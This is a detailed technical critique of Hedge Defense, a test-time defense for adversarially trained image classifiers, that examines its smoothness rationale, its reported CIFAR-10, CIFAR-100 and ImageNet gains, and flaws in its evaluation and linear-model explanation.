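The smoothest network is the most robust and the steepest has no robustness, but for the networks in between, smoothness and robustness are only loosely related. Gradient regularization gives almost the same constant as adversarial training but less than half the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 is more accurate under attack than gradient regularization (79.90% versus 62.14%), even though its constant is higher (2,145 versus 887).

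Some of the sixteenfold gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could reflect larger logits rather than a more fragile classifier, because Yang and colleagues did not divide by the margin or otherwise correct for scale. The formula works for logits or probabilities, but they probably used logits. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, so at the edge of a ball of radius 0.005 the quotient cannot exceed 400, yet the ordinary network on Restricted ImageNet averages 32,229.

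Their results also limit the argument that adversarial training flattens the true class. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resists PGD on about 93% of its training images but only 43.51% of its test images. Much of any protection that training gives the true class therefore does not carry over to new images, which are the ones a defense has to handle.

Li and Yu apply the same formula to five CIFAR-10 networks, trained with different weights on a penalty for curvature. They minimize the quotient to get a "lower bound" between 20.33 and 23.05, and maximize it to get an "upper bound" between 260.11 and 293.50. Both labels are misleading. Each network has 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, so some tiny changes to the image leave all the outputs practically unchanged, and the true minimum is close to zero. As before, the largest quotient that the search finds is a lower bound on the constant.

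If the larger figures are treated as estimates, they follow robustness only roughly. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the estimate from 293.50 to 260.11 and raises robust accuracy from 48.31% to 52.47%. But the network with a weight of 0.7 has a higher estimate than the one with 0.3 (277.85 against 268.51), yet is slightly more robust. All five estimates are about ten times Yang and colleagues' figure for adversarial training, although robustness is similar. Constants from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the formula is the same.

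Training that targets smoothness can improve robustness. Sriramanan and colleagues penalize the squared distance between the probabilities for a clean image and those for its attacked version. Their ResNet-18, a fairly small network, reaches 47.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.57% for the same architecture with standard adversarial training. They also used a different attack during training, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. Such a penalty could even be a drawback for a defense that depends on the wrong class being less stable, because it also discourages changes in the probabilities of the wrong classes.

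All of these CIFAR-10 networks are far less robust than the current leaders, whose constants may be quite different.

### The difference between the two classes

Testing whether the true class is smoother than the wrong one requires a separate estimate for each. Wu and colleagues estimated the constants of the two classes for the TRADES network on CIFAR-10 and subtracted the true class's constant from the false class's. The difference was mostly positive for attacked images where Hedge Defense corrected a wrong prediction, and mostly negative for those where it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

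This fits the paper's explanation that the defense helps when the true class is smoother and does harm otherwise. The negative values also matter because a method that always favored the true class would not have produced them.

The result is still hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues give no formula for the estimate. They do not say whether they used logits, probabilities or losses, or whether they took a gradient at one point or searched a ball. If they used losses, the sign of the difference can depend on the scale of the logits, as in the three-class example. If they used raw logits, a shift common to all of them could also change the sign.

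The choice of images also limits this result. Wu and colleagues grouped the images by what the defense did to them, and the defense follows the slopes of the losses, so we should expect some link between the outcome and the slopes. They do not report the differences for attacked images that the defense failed to correct. If the false class is usually steeper on those images too, a positive difference is not enough for the defense to work. If it is usually flatter, the true class may not be smoother on attacked images in general.

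Attacked images also call for caution because an attack often ends at the edge of the ball that adversarial training covers. If PGD has moved just 20 pixel values to the limit of 8/255, random noise around the attacked image has less than one chance in a million of keeping all 20 within the limit. Almost all of the neighborhood therefore lies outside the region where the network was trained to protect the true class. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this protection no longer holds far from the original image, and conclude that the defensive radius cannot grow indefinitely.

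### Attacking the predicted label again

Wu and colleagues' second experiment tests stability without estimating a constant. The TRADES network classifies 8,492 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They ran PGD on those images, which caused the network to misclassify 2,908 and left the other 5,584 correctly classified. They then attacked all the resulting images again, this time raising the loss of the class the network now predicted.

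| After the first attack | Images | Prediction changes in the second attack | Correct after the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,908 | 2,889 | 1,928 |
| Correct | 5,584 | 2,551 | 3,033 |
| Total | 8,492 | 5,440 | 4,961 |

The second attack changes 99.3% of the wrong predictions but only 45.7% of the correct ones. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the false classes are more vulnerable because training does not protect them.

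However, the comparison favors that conclusion. Each fooled image is near its original, which the network classifies correctly. If the second attack has the same radius as the first, there is always a point within that radius with a different prediction, so a perfect search would change all 2,908 wrong predictions no matter how smooth the two classes were. The images that resisted may have no such point nearby. Margins also matter, because a prediction with a small margin flips easily even where the slope is gentle.

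Of the fooled images, 1,928 (66%) return to the right class, although the network could have moved them to any of nine other classes. The true class is evidently still a strong alternative after a successful attack. Another 961 images move from one wrong class to another.

Suppose a defender attacked the predicted label of every incoming image and output the new prediction. Of the 5,584 images on which the first attack had failed, 3,033 would remain correct, and 1,928 of those on which it had succeeded would become correct. That makes 4,961 correct, 623 fewer than with no defense. The 4,961 figure is an upper limit on the defense's robust accuracy for these images, because the first attack did not take the defense into account.

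The rule would also greatly reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. When the network classifies a clean image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so the defender would be running the attacker's PGD attack. With the attacker's settings, this would turn about 2,908 of the 8,492 correct predictions into wrong ones.

At the rates in this experiment, the rule would break even only if the first attack fooled the network on about 41% of the images, and the actual share was 34%. A prediction that stays the same under the second attack is almost certainly right, since only 19 of the 3,052 unchanged predictions were wrong. But of the 5,440 predictions that changed, 2,889 had been wrong and 2,551 had been right, so the defender learns little from a change about whether to overturn the original answer.

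## Computing a perturbation that attacks every class at once

Attacking only the predicted label overturned almost as many correct predictions as wrong ones, so a defender needs a different target. Hedge Defense attacks all the classes at once and returns the classifier's prediction on the resulting perturbed input. Wu and colleagues named it after hedge funds, which they describe as investing in contradictory assets to limit the risk of any single one.

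### The procedure

The defender has a trained network, a defensive radius $\epsilon_d$, a step size $\eta$, a number of steps $K$, and an image $x'$ that an attacker may have changed.

1. Add independent uniform noise of up to $\epsilon_d$ to every pixel value. The result is the starting point $x''_0$.
2. Run the network on the current point, compute the loss of each class, add up the losses, and take the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixel values.
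3. Move every pixel value by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the sum. If a value is now more than $\epsilon_d$ away from its value in $x'$, move it back to that limit.
4. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, run the network on the final point $x''_K$ and output the class it predicts there.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x''_k = \Pi\left(x''_{k-1} + \eta \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla \sum_{c=1}^{C} -\log f_c(x''_{k-1})\right)\right).$$

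Hedge Defense uses the PGD attack with two changes. PGD raises the loss of the true class, which the attacker knows. The defender doesn't know it, so Hedge Defense raises the sum of the losses over all classes. PGD also stays within $\epsilon_a$ of the original image $x$, but the defender has never seen $x$, so Hedge Defense stays within $\epsilon_d$ of the image it receives. With both radii at 8/255, a pixel value can end up as much as 16/255 from where it started. The images still look much the same to a person. Wu and colleagues report that attacked and defended images generally score above 0.90 against the originals on a standard index of visual similarity, where 1.0 means identical.

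The defender runs the procedure on every input because they cannot tell which images have been attacked. The procedure must therefore do little harm to clean images and to images on which an attack has failed.

### What the summed loss measures

The sum of the losses has a simple interpretation. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $u$ to the network's prediction $f$ measures how far the prediction is from treating all classes as equally likely:

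$$\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, f) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C} \log \frac{1/C}{f_c} = -\log C - \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \log f_c$$

Multiplying by $C$ and rearranging gives

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} -\log f_c = C \cdot \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, f) + C \log C.$$

The last term does not depend on the image, so raising the summed loss is the same as moving the prediction away from uniform. Wu and colleagues give this constant as the entropy of $u$, which is $\log C$, but it should be $C \log C$ (23.0 instead of 2.3 for ten classes). The error does not affect the method, because the gradient of a constant is zero. They also tried maximizing the KL divergence directly and, as the identity implies, got the same performance.

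The paper interprets this identity in two ways. First, attacked images tend to get low-confidence predictions, so moving the prediction away from uniform may restore the sharper predictions that clean images get. Second, some researchers train networks to give near-uniform predictions on images that belong to none of the known classes, so moving away from uniform might lead towards images that resemble the training data.

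Both interpretations leave out which class the network becomes confident in. The KL divergence treats all classes alike, so a 90% prediction for the wrong class scores as high as a 90% prediction for the true class if the remaining probabilities are the same. The perturbation can therefore favor the true class only if the network makes that class easier to reach from an attacked image than the wrong one.

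The gradient shows what a step does in more detail. Summing the cross-entropy gradient over all classes gives

$$\nabla \sum_{c=1}^{C} -\log f_c = \sum_{c=1}^{C} (C f_c - 1)\, \nabla z_c.$$

Each class's logit gradient gets a weight of $C f_c - 1$, which is positive if the class has a probability above $1/C$ and negative if it has a lower one. In a made-up case with ten classes, an attack has left the wrong class slightly ahead of the true one:

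| | Probability | Loss | Weight of the logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.45 | 0.80 | +3.5 |
| True class | 0.35 | 1.05 | +2.5 |
| Each of the other eight classes | 0.025 | 3.69 | −0.75 |

The losses add up to 31.4, including 29.5 from the eight unlikely classes. If each of those classes became ten times less likely, the sum would rise by about 18, even if the wrong class kept its lead over the true one. Much of the sum that the procedure maximizes is therefore unrelated to which of the two leading classes the classifier chooses.

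The weights also complicate the description of Hedge Defense as an attack on every class. The predicted class always has a probability of at least $1/C$, so its weight is never negative. Wu and colleagues argue that the false classes dominate the gradient because they are less smooth, so the procedure pushes their logits down and the true class benefits. In the example, the negative weights of the eight unlikely classes fit this argument, but the wrong class has the largest positive weight.

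This helps on clean images. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9, that class has a weight of +8 and the others average about −0.9, so the procedure mostly reinforces a correct answer. Attacking the predicted label would instead weaken that answer, which is why it would ruin many more clean predictions than the few that Hedge Defense ruins.

### Steps, radii and cost

By default, Wu and colleagues use 20 steps of 4/255 within a defensive radius of 8/255, the same settings as for their PGD attack. The allowed range for a pixel value is 16/255 wide, so four steps can cross it. If the gradient's signs stay the same, the perturbation soon reaches a corner of the ball, and the remaining steps change little. This may be why they found that the method converges after a few steps. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses Hedge Defense as a baseline for CLIP, a model that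 matches images with text. The paper keeps the 20 steps but halves the radius to 4/255.

Wu and colleagues varied the two radii on the TRADES network. With the attack radius fixed at 8/255, every defensive radius they discuss between 4/255 and 32/255 gave a clear improvement, so a defender would not need to know the attacker's radius exactly. With the defensive radius fixed at 8/255, a larger attack radius increased the number of predictions the defense corrected, while the number it newly broke stayed about the same. Wu and colleagues conclude that Hedge Defense performs better against stronger attacks. A simpler reading is that an attack with a small radius causes few errors, so the defense has little to correct.

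These tests used the C&W attack, which makes the method look more effective than PGD does. On the TRADES network, Hedge Defense raises accuracy under C&W by 15.5 points, from 54.47% to 69.98%, but under PGD by only 3.2, from 55.83% to 58.99%. Wu and colleagues repeat the tests with PGD in an appendix. They plot both sets of results as curves without giving the values, so it is hard to tell how much of the small PGD gain remains at other radii.

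Wu and colleagues also tried attacking one randomly chosen class at each step instead of the sum. On average, the gradient for a random class is the summed gradient divided by $C$, so the two versions push in a similar direction over many steps. They report similar improvements on robust networks but give no figures. On an ordinarily trained network, the random-class version yields a robust accuracy of about $1/C$ against PGD, while the standard version yields zero. For ten classes that is 10%, the same as random guessing, so it is weak evidence that the defense has recovered the right class.

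The random version saves no computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the whole sum. The defense is slow because it takes many steps. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) count 21 forward and 20 backward passes per image for Hedge Defense, compared with one forward pass for the static model. They found that it took 46 times as long as the static model, which was the median for the nine test-time defenses they timed. The range was 2 to 518 times.

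Wu and colleagues argue that this much computation is reasonable, since the defender needs only as much as the attacker. But the defender has to process every image that arrives, not just the attacked ones. If one image in a thousand is an attack, the defender runs the 20 steps a thousand times for each time the attacker does. Using fewer steps would reduce the computation, and the fast convergence suggests that this would sacrifice little.

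### Gains on CIFAR-10

As in the noise tests, Wu and colleagues computed all the attacks in their main experiments on the static model, so the attacker doesn't know the defense exists. When Croce and colleagues attacked the defended model directly, they found no clear improvement over the static models.

The main results are for a large network by Gowal and colleagues, the most robust available at the time. The table gives its accuracy in percent at an attack radius of 8/255.

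| Attack computed on the static model | Static model | Hedge Defense | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 91.10 | 90.62 | −0.48 |
| PGD | 69.16 | 71.43 | 2.27 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 68.24 | 73.86 | 5.62 |
| APGD, targeted | 66.17 | 73.00 | 6.83 |
| DeepFool | 71.23 | 79.64 | 8.41 |
| RayS | 72.03 | 82.03 | 10.00 |
| C&W | 67.48 | 78.42 | 10.94 |
| Square | 71.76 | 83.30 | 11.54 |
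| FAB | 66.70 | 82.28 | 15.58 |
| AutoAttack | 66.16 | 72.66 | 6.50 |
| Worst case over all nine attacks | 66.15 | 68.61 | 2.46 |

The abstract of Wu and colleagues' paper reports an improvement from 66.16% to 72.66% against AutoAttack and highlights the 11.5-point improvement against Square. In the worst case, the gain is about two and a half points, still well above the 0.1 points that random noise adds to this network. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.1 points, so chance does not explain the gain.

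The pattern is similar on the other robust CIFAR-10 networks. Hedge Defense improves the worst case on all of them, by 0.9 to 5.4 points, with a median of 3.1. The AutoAttack gains range from 3.4 to 12.0 points, with a median of 7.3. Reporting only AutoAttack would therefore make the median gain look more than twice as large.

Clean accuracy falls on 18 of the 24 distinct networks, by at most 2.8 points, and rises slightly on the other six. Even by these figures, the tradeoff is poor for one network, by Zhang and colleagues. Its worst-case accuracy rises by 1.9 points, from 54.06% to 55.97%, while its clean accuracy drops from 84.52% to 81.76%.

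The two networks with identical figures are by Gowal and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues. The figures are close to those for a smaller network by Cui and colleagues, which suggests that they belong to Cui's larger network and that the results for Gowal's are missing. The medians above count the pair once.

### Why AutoAttack looks weaker than PGD

AutoAttack is meant to be a stronger test than PGD, and on the static model it is. After Hedge Defense the order reverses, with the Gowal network keeping 72.66% accuracy under AutoAttack and 71.43% under PGD. The AutoAttack software returns the original image unchanged if its attack fails or if the network already misclassifies that image, and Croce and colleagues suspect that this causes the reversal.

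Returning the clean image after a failed attack makes no difference for a static model, since the image counts as correct either way. It matters for a transferred attack, because a failed attack has often moved the image close to the decision boundary, and the defensive perturbation may then push it across. If the software returns the clean image, the defense is not tested on these near misses. PGD returns its last point whether or not the attack succeeds, so its results include them.

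Croce and colleagues tested Hedge Defense on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They found no official code, so they implemented it from the paper's description. A network by Gowal and colleagues scored 63.0% without the defense. With it, the network scored 69.2% when the attack returned only its successes and 65.9% when the attack always returned the point with the highest loss.

These two figures are close to the 70.07% under AutoAttack and 65.70% in the worst case that Wu and colleagues report for the smaller Gowal network. Croce and colleagues' appendix is inconsistent about the size of the network, but the static accuracy of 63.0% also fits the smaller one, for which Wu and colleagues report 63.2%. The reimplementation therefore seems faithful, and the treatment of failed attacks accounts for roughly half of the apparent 6.2-point gain.

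The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many correct predictions the defense breaks. When only successful attacks are counted, the gain of 6.2 points comes almost entirely from corrected errors. Including the failed attacks lowers the gain by 3.3 points, presumably mostly because the defense changes predictions that were still correct after the attack. If so, Hedge Defense breaks about one correct prediction for every two wrong ones it corrects. The true ratio may be somewhat better, because part of the difference comes from images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

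For the TRADES network, Wu and colleagues chart the predictions that the defense corrects and those it newly breaks, and they report far more corrections. They also count images that the defense moves from one wrong class to another. They regard this as a partial success against an attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer, but it doesn't improve robust accuracy because both answers are wrong.

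### Results on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and under the ℓ2 norm

On CIFAR-100, the best network's accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 37.29% to 45.00%. Its worst-case accuracy again improves much less, from 37.26% to 39.78%, and its clean accuracy falls from 69.15% to 68.67%. The worst-case accuracy of a second network, trained with adversarial weight perturbation, rises from 29.15% to 32.29%.

The two remaining CIFAR-100 networks gain 7.0 and 5.1 points, but the attacks on them look unreliable. On the static models, Square lowers accuracy by only about three points from its clean level. Worst-case accuracy is also more than five points below accuracy under the strongest single attack, so each attack failed on many images where another succeeded. On the two better networks, AutoAttack alone comes within 0.03 points of the worst case. Stronger attacks might have lowered accuracy both with and without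 the defense, with an unknown effect on the gap between them.

For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues tested two networks trained with Fast Adversarial Training, a form of adversarial training that needs less compute. They attacked with PGD only, using up to ten restarts per image. The table gives accuracy in percent under 100-step PGD.

| Network | Attack radius | Static model | Hedge Defense | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
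| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 43.38 | 45.43 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-101 | 2/255 | 44.60 | 47.08 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 30.13 | 34.71 | 4.58 |
| ResNet-101 | 4/255 | 33.18 | 38.54 | 5.36 |

The 5.4-point gain on the deeper network is larger than the PGD gain on any of the leading CIFAR-10 networks in the main results. Wu and colleagues note that the deeper network benefits more, though two networks are too few to establish a trend. For ImageNet, they report neither the clean accuracy with the defense nor the worst case over several attacks, so any loss of clean accuracy is unknown. Both networks were also fairly weak, scoring about half the 62% of the network that now leads RobustBench's ImageNet ranking.

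Running PGD for more steps strengthens the attack on the static models but not on the defended ones. For ResNet-50 at 4/255, going from 10 to 100 steps lowers static accuracy from 30.81% to 30.13% but raises accuracy with Hedge Defense from 34.42% to 34.71%. The extra steps exploit details of the static model that the defensive perturbation then disturbs, so an attacker would have to use those steps differently to beat the defense.

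Under the $\ell_2$ norm, with an attack radius of 0.5, Wu and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Clean, static | Clean, Hedge Defense | Worst case, static | Worst case, Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) | 88.51 | 87.52 | 73.66 | 75.91 |
| Rice and colleagues (2020) | 88.67 | 87.10 | 67.68 | 72.68 |
| Ding and colleagues (2020) | 88.02 | 86.82 | 66.09 | 69.79 |

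The worst-case gains of 2.3 to 5.0 points look at least as good as those under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and clean accuracy falls by 1.0 to 1.6 points. But this worst case covers only AutoAttack and its four component attacks. It leaves out PGD, which does the most damage to the defended Gowal network in the $\ell_\infty$ tests. If the AutoAttack software returned clean images after failed attacks, these gains are also probably too high for the same reason. Against FAB, plain noise and Hedge Defense perform within 0.3 points of each other on all three networks.

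### No gain without adversarial training

On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, Hedge Defense's 20 gradient steps add almost no accuracy beyond what the starting noise gives. Under every attack, accuracy with Hedge Defense is within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with noise alone. Accuracy under PGD is still zero, so the worst-case accuracy across attacks is also zero.

This fits Wu and colleagues' view that the method depends on how adversarial training affects the true class. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), a later paper on defending CLIP, likewise lists Hedge Defense's reliance on adversarially trained networks as a limitation.

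The procedure probably goes wrong because an ordinarily trained network is often almost certain of its answer, even on an attacked image. With ten classes, a predicted class with a probability near 1 has a weight of about +9 in the gradient, while each of the others has a weight of about −1. The procedure then mainly reinforces whichever class is ahead after the random start. The starting noise often undoes a FAB attack, in which case the right class stays ahead. It doesn't undo a PGD attack, so the steps make the network more certain of the wrong answer.

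### Running the procedure in reverse

Wu and colleagues also turned the defense into an attack by lowering the summed loss instead of raising it, which moves the prediction towards uniform. This attack does not use the true label, which all the standard attacks they compare require.

On the ordinarily trained network, the reversed procedure lowers accuracy from 94.78% to 21.06%. On the adversarially trained TRADES network, it lowers accuracy only from 84.92% to 79.97%, while PGD lowers it to 55.83%. Wu and colleagues accept that the procedure's practical use is limited. An attacker without labels can do better by running PGD against the network's own prediction on the clean image, which is usually the true label.

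They present the reversed attack mainly as support for the defense. They argue that if moving towards uniform destroys correct predictions, moving away from uniform should help restore them. The weights explain why moving towards uniform is destructive. Reversing the step reverses their signs, so the strongest downward push goes to the predicted class, which on a clean image is usually the right one. But it doesn't follow that moving away from uniform restores correct predictions. On a successfully attacked image, the predicted class is wrong, and moving away from uniform gives it the strongest upward push. The defense can restore the right answer only if the logits' gradients differ enough in size or direction to outweigh this stronger push.

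## Why the perturbation can restore the right class, and when it cannot

Wu and colleagues use a simple model to explain how the wrong class can lose despite this push. The model has two classes, a single number as input, and scores that are linear in that number. In this model, the defense undoes every successful attack. But the model uses a simpler loss than Hedge Defense does, and with the actual loss the same example gives the opposite result.

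### The linear model

The correct label of an input $x$ is +1 if $x$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The two classes have the scores

$$z_{+}(x) = \begin{cases} k_t x & x > 0 \\ k_f x & x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad z_{-}(x) = \begin{cases} -k_f x & x > 0 \\ -k_t x & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

On both sides of zero, the score of the true class has a slope of size $k_t$ and the score of the false class has a slope of size $k_f$. Wu and colleagues assume that $k_f$ is much larger. They also assume that the learned classifier's score for +1 is too low by $\zeta(k_t + k_f)$, which shifts the boundary from 0 to $\zeta$. The margin of class +1 becomes $(k_t + k_f)(x - \zeta)$.

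Let $k_t = 1$, $k_f = 10$ and $\zeta = 3$, and let the attack and defensive radii both be 8. The model excludes clean inputs within 8 of zero, because an attacker could move them across the true boundary. Suppose the attacker moves a clean input from 10 to 2. The new point is still on the positive side of the true boundary but below the learned one, so the classifier outputs −1.

The defender then lowers the sum of the two scores, which in this model stands in for raising the summed loss. Around 2, the sum has slope 1 − 10 = −9, so the defender lowers it by increasing the input, and an increase of 8 brings the input back to 10.

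| | Position | Score of +1 | Score of −1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 10 | −23 | −100 | +1 (right) |
| After the attack | 2 | −31 | −20 | −1 (wrong) |
| After the defense | 10 | −23 | −100 | +1 (right) |

The attack succeeds only on inputs between 8 and 11, and the defense returns all of them to their original values. The defense moves clean inputs further from zero, so it causes none of them to be misclassified. Splitting the move into several smaller steps gives the same result, because the slopes stay the same along the way.

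The defense also helps when the learned boundary is off by more than the attacker can move an input. With $\zeta = 12$, the classifier misclassifies inputs between 8 and 12 even without an attack. A defensive radius of 8 corrects only the errors caused by the attack, which fall on inputs between 12 and 20, while a radius of 12 would also correct the classifier's own errors.

Swapping the slopes makes the defense fail. With $k_t = 10$ and $k_f = 1$, the sum of the scores around 2 has slope +9, so the defender moves the input down by 8 to −6, where the classifier still predicts −1. The defense also harms clean inputs, moving one at 10 down to 2, just as the attacker would have done. Wu and colleagues point out this failure and use it to explain why Hedge Defense turns some correct predictions into wrong ones in their experiments.

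The model assumes that the class with the flatter score changes at 0, the true boundary, although the learned boundary is at 3. This assumption is stronger than it may seem. It means that the flatter score at the attacked input belongs to the true class, so a defender could identify that class by comparing slopes, without perturbing the input. Wu and colleagues note that only the learned scores need this pattern, so the true scores can have any slopes. Training still has to put the change of slope at the true boundary while misplacing the learned boundary. Adversarial training might do something like this, but the measured differences in smoothness are too few and too ambiguous to establish it.

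### The same example with a softmax

Hedge Defense doesn't lower the sum of the scores. It raises the sum of the cross-entropy losses, which depend on the softmax probabilities. A short calculation from the paper's own definitions shows how much this matters. If $m$ is the margin of class +1, the losses of the two classes are $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ and $\log(1 + e^{m})$, and their sum is

$$\log\left[(1 + e^{-m})(1 + e^{m})\right] = \log(2 + e^{m} + e^{-m}) = \log(2 + 2\cosh m).$$

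This function is symmetric in $m$. Its minimum is $\log 4$, at the decision boundary, and it grows with the classifier's confidence in either class. Its gradient, $\tanh(m/2)\,\nabla m$, points away from the learned boundary whichever side the input is on.

In the example, $m = 11(x - 3)$. The attacked input at 2 has a margin of −11, so raising the summed loss moves it down to −6, where the margin is −99. The classifier still gives the wrong answer, with more confidence. A better search wouldn't help, because within the defender's reach, from −6 to 10, the summed loss is highest at −6, where it is about 99, compared with about 77 at 10.

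Different slopes would not help either. The margin depends only on $k_t + k_f$, so swapping the two slopes has no effect here, whereas in the linear model the slopes determined the outcome.

The two versions disagree because the summed loss has two parts:

$$\sum_{c} -\log f_c = -(z_+ + z_-) + 2\log(e^{z_+} + e^{z_-})$$

The linear model keeps only $-(z_+ + z_-)$, which has a slope of +9 at the attacked input. The part it drops has a slope of −20 there, so the total slope is −11. At 2, the loss of the true class has a slope of size 11, while the loss of the false class has a slope of size about 0.0002. Attacking both classes is therefore practically the same as attacking the true one, which the attacker has just done.

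The part that the linear model keeps can change without any change in the classifier's behavior. Adding $5.5x$ to both scores leaves every probability unchanged but changes the slopes at $x = 2$ to 6.5 and −4.5. The sum of the slopes is now positive, so lowering the sum of the scores moves the input the wrong way.

So the slope argument does not carry over to a two-class softmax, where only the random start can restore the right class. Uniform noise of up to 8 puts the starting point between −6 and 10. In 7 draws out of 16 it lands above the boundary at 3, and the ascent then continues to 10, where the classifier is correct. The same noise puts a clean input at 10 below the boundary in 1 draw out of 16, and the ascent then takes it to 2, which breaks a correct prediction. For an image, the chance of recovery is much lower than 7 in 16, because the effects of noise on thousands of pixel values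 mostly cancel.

Without the noise, the two-class procedure only reinforces the current prediction. Croce and colleagues raise this objection to the anti-adversary layer, a defense that explicitly reinforces the current prediction, and conclude that it has the same decision boundary as the static model. They did see occasional flips in the prediction, but they attributed these to numerical inaccuracy, and the flips disappeared with smaller steps.

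### Ten classes

Wu and colleagues tested their method on datasets with at least ten classes, where the summed loss gives the perturbation more opportunity to restore the right class. On these datasets, the ascent weights the gradient of each logit $z_j$ by $C f_j - 1$, as in the previous section.

If the network is almost certain of a wrong class, the ascent mainly reinforces that class, much as it does with two classes. Ordinarily trained networks often make this kind of error under attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compared the confidence of 14 such networks on clean images and on images attacked with PGD. A randomly chosen clean image got higher confidence than an attacked one in 37% of comparisons at an attack radius of 2/255, but in only 2.3% at 8/255. Raising confidence further can't correct these errors, which is consistent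 with Hedge Defense's zero accuracy under PGD on an ordinarily trained network.

Adversarially trained networks tend to be less certain after an attack. Suppose the false class has a probability of 0.40, the true class 0.35, and each of the other eight 0.03125. The weights are +3 for the false class, +2.5 for the true class and −0.6875 for each of the rest. The ascent therefore favors raising both leading logits, and the true class trails by only $\log(0.40/0.35)$, or about 0.13. Whether it overtakes the false class depends on how the two logits respond to changes in the pixels.

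Since a common shift of all the logits has no effect, we can measure each logit relative to the average of the eight unlikely ones. Their contributions then cancel, and the gradient of the summed loss is $3\nabla z_f + 2.5\nabla z_t$, where $f$ stands for the false class and $t$ for the true one. A small step along this gradient changes the true class's lead, $z_t - z_f$, in proportion to

$$2.5\,\|\nabla z_t\|^2 - 3\,\|\nabla z_f\|^2 + 0.5\,\nabla z_t \cdot \nabla z_f.$$

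This is positive only if the true class's logit is the steeper of the two. The required ratio of steepness is 1.2 if the gradients point in opposite directions and falls towards 1 as their directions align.

This is close to the opposite of the paper's explanation. In the example, the true class's loss is flatter than the false class's loss only if the true class's logit is also flatter than the false class's logit. In that case, a plain gradient step would increase the false class's lead.

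Wu and colleagues' intuition holds for the two leading losses alone: if the defender raises their sum, the class with the steeper loss becomes less likely relative to the other. But the other eight losses have the opposite effect. A small step raises them by lifting the leading logits, which makes the unlikely classes less likely, and the steeper of the two leading logits rises more.

Hedge Defense doesn't take plain gradient steps, however. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount no matter how much it matters. This can reverse the result, as a made-up image with three pixel values shows:

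| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the true logit | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the false logit | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the summed loss | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Change in the true class's lead per unit increase | +2.3 | −1 | −1 |

A plain gradient step barely moves pixel 1 and moves the other two a lot, so the true class falls further behind. A sign step raises all three equally, and the true class gains 2.3 − 1 − 1 = 0.3 for each unit of movement. If the slopes stay the same, it takes the lead after the pixels have moved by about 0.45. The true class also has the smoother loss by the measure that goes with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, since its absolute slopes add up to 2.05 and those of the false class add up to 2.26. The defense can therefore work when the condition that Wu and colleagues name holds.

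A small change in slope can reverse this result. If the true logit's slope on pixel 1 is 1.1 instead of 1.3, the slope of the summed loss there becomes −0.25. The defender then lowers pixel 1, and the true class loses 4.1 per unit of movement. The defense now fails, even though the true class's loss is even smoother than before. A Lipschitz constant adds up the slopes regardless of which pixels they belong to or whether the two classes depend on the same pixels, so it can't determine whether the defense works.

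### Random starts, large steps and real networks

The calculation above describes one small step from one point. Hedge Defense begins with noise and then takes steps of 4/255, half the usual defensive radius. Both the noise and the larger steps can produce corrections that the calculation does not account for.

If an attacked image is very close to the decision boundary, the noise can move it back across, and the ascent then reinforces the right class. This happens often after FAB but rarely after PGD. The noise also changes where the network computes its first gradient, which could matter if the loss surface is strongly curved near the attacked image.

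With two classes, the summed loss is lowest at the decision boundary, so gradient ascent with sufficiently small steps would never cross it, because it would first have to reduce the loss. A large step can cross the boundary if the loss surface is curved, because it can land where the gradient at the starting point no longer describes the network. Such a step may correct a misclassified image, but it may also cause a correctly classified one to be misclassified.

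The probabilities also change as the image moves, and so do the weights. If a third class's probability rises enough, its weight becomes positive and the unlikely classes no longer cancel. If the true class's probability has fallen below 0.1, its weight is negative and the ascent initially pushes the image away from that class.

The calculation therefore doesn't prove that the defense fails on real networks. Wu and colleagues found that, against transferred attacks, the defense corrected many more predictions than it broke, so the gradients of adversarially trained networks, or the large steps, must favor the true class fairly often. The linear model doesn't explain why. Greater smoothness of the true class doesn't guarantee a correction, and it isn't necessary for one if the true logit is steep enough. A better test would record the gradients of both leading logits on every attacked image,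 including those the defense fails to correct, and check how often the gradients predict whether the defense succeeds.

### Inputs with two possible labels

Some errors can't be prevented by any defense, whatever the network's gradients look like. The linear model avoids them by leaving out clean inputs within 8 of zero, which Wu and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Suppose the classifier receives an input at 4. It may be a clean input with label +1, or an input with label −1 that the attacker moved up by 8 from −4. The defender sees the same number in both cases and has to treat it the same way, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

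The slopes don't help here either. If the attacker moves a positive input from 5 to −3, the flatter score at −3 belongs to class −1, and lowering the summed scores moves the input further in the wrong direction, to −11. Wu and colleagues remark that this adds no error, because the classifier was already wrong.

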